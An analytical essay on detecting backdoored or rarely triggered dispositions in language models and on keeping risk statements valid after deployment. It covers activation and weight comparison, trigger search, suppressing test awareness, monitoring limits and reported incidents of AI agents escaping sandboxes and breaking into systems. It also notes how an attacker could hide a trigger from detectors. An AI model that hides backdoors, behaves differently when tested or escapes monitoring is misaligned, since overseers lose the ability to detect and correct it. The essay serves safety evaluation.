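*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that finetuning left strong traces in models' activations, even on unrelated text. The researchers took 33 models with planted facts, preferences or bad advice and compared each with its original version. They ran both versions on 10,000 random pieces of text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they translated this difference into words, the words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had learned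 to prefer cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models.

But the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, so a disposition that a model picks up by accident during broad training probably leaves much weaker traces. Most of the planted behaviours also weren't tied to a rare trigger, so the experiment mainly shows that researchers can detect what a model was narrowly trained on.

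In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested conditional behaviour more directly. They trained a second, presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed. The second model had never seen the trigger, so it couldn't have learned how the suspect responded to it.

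In one experiment, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts, none of which matched the trigger exactly. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise was 2.7 above. So the disposition was visible on inputs similar in meaning to the trigger, even though those inputs didn't make the model quote Voldemort.

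This could make a search far easier. If a trigger occurs once in 10 million inputs but inputs close to it occur once in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of containing the trigger but will contain about ten of the inputs close to it. The benefit depends on how far the effect spreads. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary string of characters, because no other inputs are close to it in meaning.

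Haselhorst and colleagues also tested released models that might censor political topics. These models are closer to a naturally occurring case than a planted backdoor is. Prompts on topics politically sensitive in China gave a clear signal on Qwen2.5, but the signal on DeepSeek was too weak to stand out. Even a clear signal in this test may show only that two companies trained their models to refuse different things. The researchers say a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

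### Comparing weights

If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the change from training is

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

A developer can calculate the weight change, ΔW, without any inputs, but working out what the change does is difficult. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to break ΔW into separate directions, ranked by how much each contributes to the change. The method records the range of activations on ordinary inputs along the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then flags any input whose activations fall outside that range. On models with planted backdoors, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered answers the first time they appeared, with false alarms on less than 1% of harmless inputs.

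The method needs no data to find the directions, but it uses ordinary traffic to set the normal range along each one. After n inputs, the next input from the same traffic has at most about a 2 in n chance of setting a new high or low along any one direction. For a model with 32 layers, the method tracks 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. In practice it took fewer. But the guarantee assumes the traffic doesn't change, so a new use of the model could produce many false alarms.

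Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three popular released models with nothing planted in them for the study. They found signs that the developers had concentrated on areas such as mathematics, emoji and how to write prompts for an image generator. So weight comparison can reveal unknown effects of training, at least when the training changed the model a lot. A rare disposition learned from a handful of examples may not be among the largest changes.

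Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It measures how strongly ΔW responds to each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is almost useless, because two harmless training runs from the same starting model also produce similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean training runs. For a backdoor with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" stood out most among the 49,152 tokens. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

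All of these models had fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites work in which the AUROC of a method for detecting poisoned models from their weights fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The weights that revealed the trigger weren't necessary for the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored them to their original values. An attacker who knew that these weights revealed the trigger could hide it without giving up the backdoor. This matters less for a disposition that arose by accident, because no attacker is trying to hide it.

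Accidental dispositions create another problem, because these comparisons need a model without the disposition. If the disposition comes from the developer's usual training data, the developer's other models trained on that data may have it too, and using them as the baseline would hide it. Comparing with the model from before any of this training avoids that problem, but ΔW then also includes every intended change.

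### Suppressing a model's sense that it is being tested

Researchers can also change a model's activations. In activation steering, they add or subtract a direction while the model runs. If the direction represents being in a test, subtracting it might show how the model would behave if it mistook the test for real use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites Anthropic's work of this kind on Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. He uses the example to argue for methods that researchers can check on current models.

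When Anthropic did this to Claude Mythos Preview, it found modest increases in misaligned behaviour. These suggest that ordinary tests had made the model look slightly safer than it was, though Anthropic doesn't claim that the technique would reliably reveal hidden misalignment.

Steering could partly make up for the lack of realistic tests by changing how the model represents a test input. However, the input itself stays the same. If the model misbehaves only when a working payment system is present, removing its representation of being tested may not reveal the misbehaviour in a test without one. Steering can also damage the model more generally, which might itself increase bad behaviour. Removing random directions of the same size would help to show whether this had happened.

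### Could researchers understand the whole mechanism?

Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) responds to the view in Amodei's essay that research on model internals is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. This view, which Nanda used to hold, rests on the reasonable intuition that a deceptive AI can easily fake good answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts.

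Nanda accepts that behavioural testing is deeply flawed, but argues that methods for studying a model's internals are just as flawed. These methods always describe the model's activations with some error. Networks also seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and are hard to separate. He adds that researchers have no ground truth to check their interpretations against, and that proving a model contains no deception is very difficult. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and doubts that either approach can reach it for a superintelligent system without a breakthrough. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

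A commenter on Nanda's post proposes a way around the problem of proving absence. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another commenter replies that existing explanations capture at most 20–50% of the small parts they try to explain, and nobody has reached the level of understanding the proposal requires. If 99.9% meant that the explanation predicted the model's behaviour on that share of sampled inputs, a disposition that appears on 1 input in 100,000 could easily be among the exceptions.

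Nanda still sees value in studying internals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and recommended a portfolio of methods. In his post, he writes that studying internals can provide a "de-correlated signal", meaning that it may catch some problems that behavioural tests miss. One commenter argues that this is plausible because companies train their models' outputs heavily to look friendly, so the internals of released models could be more revealing than the outputs.

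### How much does a second method add?

Suppose a behavioural search misses a disposition with probability m₁ and a method that examines internals misses it with probability m₂. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Take m₁ = 20% and m₂ = 50%, with no false alarms. If the model had a 10% chance of having the disposition beforehand, the probability after two clean results is:

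| Correlation between misses | Chance that both methods miss | Remaining probability of the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.2% |

The behavioural search alone would leave a probability of 2.2%. If the methods are independent, the second one halves the remaining risk, even though it misses half of all dispositions. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest possible with these numbers, the second method adds nothing because it misses everything the first one misses.

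The second method's usefulness depends on how many of the first method's misses it catches. A method that finds only 30% of all dispositions, but half of those that the behavioural search misses, would be as useful as the independent method in the table.

Two methods that depend on the same test inputs will tend to miss the same failures. If a trigger occurs once in 10 million inputs, 300,000 tests have a 97% chance of not containing it, so a probe that reads the model's activations during those tests will usually have nothing to detect, however good it is. Comparing weights, or looking for effects on inputs near the trigger, is more likely to add evidence that the tests don't provide.

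Measuring the correlation, like measuring detection power, requires models with known dispositions. Suppose auditors try both methods on 56 models with planted dispositions, the number in AuditBench, and the behavioural search misses 11. If the second method catches 5 of those 11, its true success rate on such cases could be from about 17% to 77%. The chance that both methods miss a disposition would then be between 5% and 16%, and that range applies only to dispositions like the planted ones.

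## How can a risk statement stay valid after release?

Tests, audits and readings of a model's internals describe the model at one time and under particular conditions. People will rely on a developer's published conclusions from them for months while users, tools and the model's standing instructions change. A conclusion stays valid only if the developer works out what it depends on and notices when one of those things changes.

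### What developers claim

Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models in words instead of estimating a failure rate. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 separates "pervasive" misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which includes rare dispositions that only certain inputs trigger. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe pervasive misalignment exists without its knowledge. It claims only that the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment it doesn't know about is low.

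These claims depend mainly on the assumption that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. They don't refer to any distribution of inputs. If the assumption is right, months of use without such evidence are a good sign. Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, and that its monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five, but only a 50% chance if the model needs just one attempt to succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

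Anthropic has changed its risk ratings several times. In April 2026, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In June, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, as "very low". In July, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. In August, Anthropic raised its general rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Because Opus 5's rating relied partly on the comparison with Fable 5, any new doubt about Fable 5 applies to Opus 5 too.

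A rating can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first in a series planned for every three to six months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later raised a February rating from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, not because the traffic had changed.

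OpenAI's system cards instead forecast failure rates by replaying conversations. The table compares the main statements:

| Statement | Claim | Basis | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 pilot report | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Mostly evidence up to 20 August 2025 | Extends to later models within a stated scope |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Alignment risk from Opus 5 is very low | Comparison with Fable 5 and new tests | One model |
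| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment risk in high-stakes settings is low | Limited covert capabilities, audits and monitoring | Coverage date of 15 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, system cards | Forecast rates for known kinds of misbehaviour | Replay of an earlier model's filtered traffic | Failures in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages |

The pilot report's scope comes closest to an expiry condition, since a model outside that scope needs a new assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the scope in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A coverage date only shows which evidence Anthropic considered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that a month between that date and publication now "seems like quite a while". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is more explicit about time, assessing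 the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March.

Outside reviewers can check whether a statement follows from its evidence, but they need access to check the evidence itself. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

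In May 2026, Redwood Research compared how companies deal with misalignment that spreads between copies of a model after release. It found no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk in Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 system card, xAI's Grok 4.1 model card or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, although OpenAI had published much more relevant evidence than the other two. Meta combined its evidence on Muse Spark into an overall assessment but didn't mention this spread. Only Anthropic discussed it explicitly, in its report on Mythos Preview.

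Redwood Research thought Anthropic's analysis was largely good but complained that its overall assessment seemed to ignore the problem. In that assessment, Anthropic by default treated the model's motivations at the start of deployment as representative of the whole period. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to add spread between copies of the model as a separate risk pathway and to discuss how stable the model's motivations would be. No company appears to have replied publicly. None of the eight pathways in Anthropic's August report is specifically about such spread, though one, a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, could lead to it.

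### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965.

A safety case for a coding agent might claim that the agent won't seriously damage a company's systems in the next three months. Test results could support a narrower claim that it rarely attempts anything damaging. Trials with planted attacks could show that a monitor catches most attempts, and a security review could show that access controls limit the damage from the rest.

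Each piece of evidence depends on an assumption about deployment. The test results apply only if real tasks resemble the tests, and the monitor's success rate applies only if real attempts resemble the planted ones. The security review applies only until someone gives the agent new permissions. A change in use can therefore invalidate part of the argument even if the main claim still sounds reasonable.

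*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "deployment" to mean both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real tasks, and it counts publishing a model's weights as deployment. If the safety case fails, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall published weights.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify a release, and tend to argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

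The criticism is fair for a claim that has to stay valid as use changes. But AI developers can't yet explain most of a model's behaviour the way an aircraft engineer can explain why a wing will hold. More records of the model's training would help only if developers could use them to predict what it does on unusual inputs.

OpenAI acknowledges some of this difficulty. In September 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities bring new complexity. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model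 moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. These reviews happen when access widens, so a gradual change in how the public uses a model wouldn't trigger one.

### Monitoring after release

A developer who forecasts a failure rate can measure the real rate after release and withdraw the claim if the rate is too high. Suppose the claim is 1 failure in 100,000 messages and the developer grades a random million messages from live traffic. If the claim is correct, about 10 failures should appear. An alarm set at 16 or more failures would go off about 5% of the time if the claim is correct, and 84% of the time if the real rate is double the claimed one. For a claim of 1 in 10 million, the same test would require 100 million graded messages.

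OpenAI uses a similar check to monitor its agents. Simple classifiers first screen the agents' activity, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what they pass for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Each failure found in that 5% suggests about 20 in everything the classifiers passed. Reviewers can catch a failure only if it appears in the sample and they recognise it. A kind of failure that escaped the classifiers 59 times would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that escaped only once would have a 5% chance.

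Drift detection looks for changes in the inputs, so it can give a warning before failures occur. A developer can count how often each known type of input appears, or train a classifier to distinguish this month's messages from those used in testing. If the classifier does better than chance on messages it wasn't trained on, the traffic has changed.

The size of a change in traffic is a poor guide to the risk. When a school year starts, homework might rise from 5% of messages to 10% and set off an alarm, although the model handles homework well. If feature F from the earlier example goes from 1 in 10 million messages to 1 in 100,000, the failure rate rises a hundredfold, but a sample of 100,000 messages contains only about one with F. Drift detection is more useful when the change is easy to recognise, as with a new tool, a new business customer or an output format that has never appeared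 before.

Some inputs will be of a new kind even if the traffic is stable. Auditors can estimate the share of such inputs with the Good–Turing method, which they can also use for new kinds of misbehaviour. If 2,000 kinds of input each appear once in a log of a million messages, about 0.2% of the next messages will be of a kind that isn't in the log. Tests that draw only on the log will miss all of these kinds.

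### Gradual release and re-testing

A developer can also release a model to a few users and expand only while it runs without failures. If each stage is small enough to have a 90% chance of no failure under Littlewood and Strigini's prior, a developer starting from 300,000 tests would need 56 stages to reach 100 million messages.

The chance of completing all of them without a failure is still only about 0.3%, the same as if the developer had released the model to everyone at once. The benefit is that a failure is likely to occur while the model has fewer users, and the developer can stop there. This works only if the developer notices the failure and can repair the damage, and if early users resemble later ones. If the first users are employees and enthusiasts, the developer will learn little from them about how the model responds to a vulnerable teenager.

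Some changes, such as a new tool, call for new tests immediately. If 1% of messages use the tool and the developer runs 300 tests of it without a failure, those messages still add 1 in 10,000 to the bound on the overall failure rate.

Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a few internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is a sensible check on known failures, but it provides little evidence about failures that had not yet happened. Re-testing only when the developer changes something is also not enough, because users can combine existing tools in new ways without any such change.

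If the first failure is catastrophic, measuring the failure rate afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. Gradual release makes such a failure less likely in the early stages but doesn't reduce the harm when it occurs. Drift detection and re-testing could prevent the failure, but only if the developer recognises the relevant change in time.

### Bishop's model

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, asks how many failures will occur in total if engineers fix each fault after it shows itself. Suppose a failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix, which is the chance of diagnosing the fault multiplied by the chance of repairing it correctly. The expected number of failures from one fault is then

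1 × p_fix + 2 × (1 − p_fix) × p_fix + … = 1/p_fix

If there are N dangerous faults and a failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, then over the whole life of the system

expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

This formula includes neither the initial failure rate nor the operational profile. A change in use therefore affects when the failures happen but not the bound on their total number, provided the estimate of N includes faults that only new kinds of use would reveal.

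In Bishop's aviation example, a fleet has one dangerous fault. Engineers have a 0.1 probability of fixing it after each failure, and 1 failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The formula gives an expected 10 failures and 0.01 accidents, provided airlines ground the whole fleet after each failure until the repair attempt is over.

If the aircraft keep flying, more failures can occur before the repair. Let λ be the failure rate and τ(t) the fleet's total hours of use by time t. Bishop finds the time t′ at which λτ(t′) = N/p_fix and adds the repair delay Δt. The expected number of failures is then at most λτ(t′ + Δt), as long as use is steady or growing. He assumes that manufacturers sell 10 units a month and that each runs 60% of the time. His formulas give these totals for a three-month delay, compared with five years of use without repairs:

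| Initial failures per hour | Expected failures without repairs | Expected failures with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,900 | 58 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 790 | 21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 79 | 13 |

With repairs, a hundredfold difference in the initial failure rate changes the total only about fourfold. (For the middle row, Bishop reports an average of 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target of 1. His formula gives half the fleet hours he uses there, so the figure should be about 2.7.)

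Bishop concedes that early users could face a higher risk and that regulators don't currently accept this kind of argument. He suggests using it to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults, because an accident is still unlikely even if that claim is wrong.

Several of his assumptions are doubtful for AI models. For example, engineers must notice a failure and work out its cause before they can fix it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It missed one from January 2026 and found it only in August (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Subtle sabotage could be much harder to notice. If only 1 failure in 1,000 leads a developer to diagnose and fix the disposition behind it, each disposition is expected to cause 1,000 failures before it is fixed.

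Bishop also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, whereas retraining can change behaviour unrelated to its target. If each repair introduces g new faults on average, the total number of faults grows from N to N/(1 − g), which is double when g is one half and unbounded when g reaches 1. Nobody has a good estimate of N for a language model. Bishop could assume a single dangerous fault because engineers had analysed the software thoroughly. A model could have many dispositions without clear boundaries, and Dubiński and colleagues found that safety training can suppress one in ordinary conversations while leaving it in others.

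The repair delay matters far more for a popular chatbot than for an aircraft. When use is constant, Bishop's bound becomes

N/p_fix + λ × (uses during the delay)

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million messages a day and has one fault that causes a failure in 1 message in 100,000. If each failure has a 0.1 chance of leading to a repair (p_fix = 0.1) and repairs are immediate, we expect 10 failures. If the chatbot keeps running for a week before the repair, we expect about 7,000 more, and the total again depends on the initial failure rate. To keep the extra failures below 10, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 70 million.

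Stopping the model quickly would avoid this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Its teams should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, adds that OpenAI can now stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds. After a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Suspending a public chatbot every time one user met a rare failure would be much harder.

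Early detection can also reduce p_acc, if serious harm takes time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's new monitoring, run on a replay of the records, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had improved the monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack. The monitoring flagged a September escape within 15 minutes, which is better evidence.

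If the first failure is certain to be catastrophic, p_acc is 1 and the bound on expected accidents is at least N, even with perfect repairs. The bound is then reassuring only if N is well below 1, which means the model probably has no such disposition. Bishop's assumption that p_acc is constant is also doubtful for a model that waits until safeguards are weak, because its failures would be more likely to cause harm than the ones engineers had studied.

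### A model statement

The following statement is for Tern 2, an invented office and coding agent. All its numbers are invented too.

> This statement covers severe unauthorised actions, such as deleting or sending data without the user's permission. We measure risk per task, and a task runs from the user's request until Tern 2 stops working. We drew 600,000 tasks at random from our app's September 2026 traffic, at most one per user, and replayed them with Tern 2. Our grader, which catches 80% of severe actions in validation tests, flagged none. We claim with 95% confidence that Tern 2 takes a severe unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 160,000 tasks from that traffic. At 2 million tasks a day, 12 such actions a day would be consistent with our evidence. For later traffic, the bound is 1 in 40,000 if no kind of task becomes more than four times as common as in September. Four auditors with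 access to the weights and training data also spent a total of 480 hours looking for deliberate deception and sabotage. They found none and stopped when their time ran out. In blind trials, the same procedure found 11 of 14 planted dispositions, so we claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 53% of dispositions like those. We exclude use through the programming interface, users who opted out of data sharing, tasks longer than two hours, groups of agents, deliberate attacks, harm that our grader cannot recognise, and tasks that depend on events or tools from after September. Our tests cannot rule out actions that would be catastrophic even once, so for those we rely on access controls that stop Tern 2 from making payments or changing backups. This statement expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if we retrain Tern 2, change its standing instructions, add a tool or offer it to a new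 group of customers. It also expires if any of the 400 kinds of task we track becomes more than four times as common as in September, if we confirm three severe actions in one week among 100,000 randomly graded live tasks, or if Tern 2 gets past an access control even once.

If Tern 2 failed at a rate of exactly 1 in 160,000 tasks, it would reach three confirmed actions in about 1 week out of 70. At a rate of 1 in 40,000, it would reach three in about 1 week out of 3.

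The company can check the fourfold limit for the 400 kinds of task it tracks, but not for a feature it doesn't know about. Suppose Tern 2 fails half the time on tasks with such a feature, and the feature goes from appearing in 1 in 10 million tasks to 1 in 1,000. The company would find about 40 failures in its next weekly sample, and the claim would end, but by then Tern 2 would have taken about 7,000 severe unauthorised actions.
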